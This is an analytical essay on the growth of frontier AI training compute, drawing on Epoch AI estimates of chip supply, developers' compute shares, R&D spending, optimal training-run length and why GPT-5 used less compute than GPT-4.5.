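According to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models grows 5x a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year. Chip sales grew about 6x in 2023, after ChatGPT launched. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

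The first rate describes single training runs and the second describes new chips for every purpose, but they are connected:

compute of a run = world's chips × developer's share × run's share of the developer's chips × length × utilisation

Here the world's chips are measured by their combined peak speed. If that total grows 2.5x a year, the product of the other four factors must double every year for the largest run to grow 5x. This can last for a while, but neither utilisation nor any of the shares can exceed 100%.

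Total AI compute was still tripling in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, the other factors would need to grow only 1.7x a year. But the total eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it, so if sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total's growth will eventually slow to 2.5x a year too.

Most of the growth in frontier training compute comes from spending. According to the Epoch AI dashboard, training costs are rising 3.5x a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives 5.2x, close to the measured 5x. The match may be partly luck, because the periods differ and Cottier and colleagues' estimate that training costs have grown 2.4x a year since 2016 would give only 3.6x.

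### The leading developers' share of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were already running. The chips sold to date had the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in use if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

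Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives newer estimates for five developers. The last column compares them with a total of 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
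| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Only OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity over time. It reported this as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into a 17-fold increase in computing power, or about 4x a year, so OpenAI's capacity grew faster than the world total.

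Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, two of the leading developers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue helps pay for this. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

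These figures are in dollars and include the cost of serving customers. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, Anthropic's compute grows about 6x a year and OpenAI's about 4.5x. Those rates are probably too high for 2026, because Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year.

The next table shows how long this could last. It gives the date when OpenAI and Anthropic would together hold all of the world's AI compute, starting from their 18% share at the end of 2025.

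| Growth of the two companies' compute | World total grows 3x a year | World total grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both 4x a year | late 2031 | mid-2029 |
| Anthropic 6x, OpenAI 4.5x | early 2029 | spring 2028 |

None of this is a forecast, because growth at OpenAI and Anthropic would have to slow well before these dates unless total supply grew faster. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it themselves. Once OpenAI and Anthropic's share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

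Epoch AI calculates that if chips improve 1.49x a year, growing the total 4x a year would require investment in AI chips and data centres to grow about 2.7x a year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is more than 6% of the current world economy. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

### How far one run can outgrow a developer's chips

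A single training run can grow faster than its developer's total compute for a while, because it normally uses only a small part of that compute. A nine-month run on all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, at 40% utilisation, could have reached about 1.6e28 FLOP, or 33 times Grok 4's estimated training compute. If the compute of the largest run had grown 5x a year since Grok 4, it would have been about 1.1e27 FLOP by then, a fifteenth of that maximum. If it kept growing 5x a year while OpenAI's chips grew 2.5x, the largest run would use all of them after about four years, leaving none for experiments or customers.

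Longer runs provide some growth without more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. But a developer who starts early has to use older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor G each year, the value of a run of T years that must finish by a fixed date is proportional to

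T × G^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 / ln(G). Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so G is 4.05 and the best run length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stops growing and nothing else changes, compute growth falls from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but that would use up their share of the supply sooner.

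### Most research compute goes elsewhere

Final training runs, which produce the released models, account for a small part of research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies, where the rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work. The last column below is the product of the paper's figures.

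| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so their totals are company figures. The cost of final runs is an estimate for all three developers. The shares are based on spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

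The gap between two developers' budgets can differ from the gap in their training compute. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only about 15 times as much on final runs. For Z.ai, the ratios are 23 and 18. Developers behind the frontier can learn from published results and from the leaders' models, so they may need fewer experiments and be able to spend a larger share of their budget on the final run. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question.

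Even if followers benefit in this way, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* casts doubt on whether the benefit can make up for having a tenth of the compute. A follower still has to work out which ideas succeed and then spend months on a new training run, while the leaders move further ahead.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

A developer's best model need not be its largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI has not published either figure, and the estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total research compute probably grew, since its projected spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

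Epoch AI's explanation is a change in post-training, the stage after pretraining. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train reasoning models that made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods, a model could reach the same performance as before using about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining, instead of $200 million, to reach that performance.

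OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too much time, data and experimental compute while competitors were catching up or ahead. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This account of OpenAI's motives is plausible, but it comes from outside the company.

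Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. That is growth of at most about 1.6x a year. At 5x a year, compute would have grown 56-fold over that period.

Epoch AI expected the pattern to be temporary. Post-training initially used so little of the total compute that developers could multiply it without adding much, but after about another year of such growth it would make up a large share. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of its training compute, so the prediction remains untested.

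### What this does to a top-5 trend

A top-5 trend follows the largest training runs, so it can keep rising quickly while the best models grow slowly. It may also fail to show when developers switch to smaller models. The fit excludes models outside the top 5, so they can't pull the line down.

Suppose developers release a record-setting model every six months, and training compute grows exactly 5x a year. After ten models, they change strategy and release two smaller but better models over the next year.

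| Compute of the two new models | In the top 5? | Fitted growth |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the record | yes | 3.4x a year |
| A thirtieth of the record | no | 5x a year |

The larger cut leaves the measured trend unchanged, because the only sign of it is that no new frontier models appear. The same could happen with GPT-5. When GPT-5 came out, the fifth-largest recorded training run was Llama 4 Behemoth, at about 5.2e25 FLOP. If GPT-5 used less than that, it doesn't affect the top-5 trend, even though it was OpenAI's best model at the time. It would still count as a notable model, and it would help raise the median if it used more than the 2025 median of about 4e24 FLOP.
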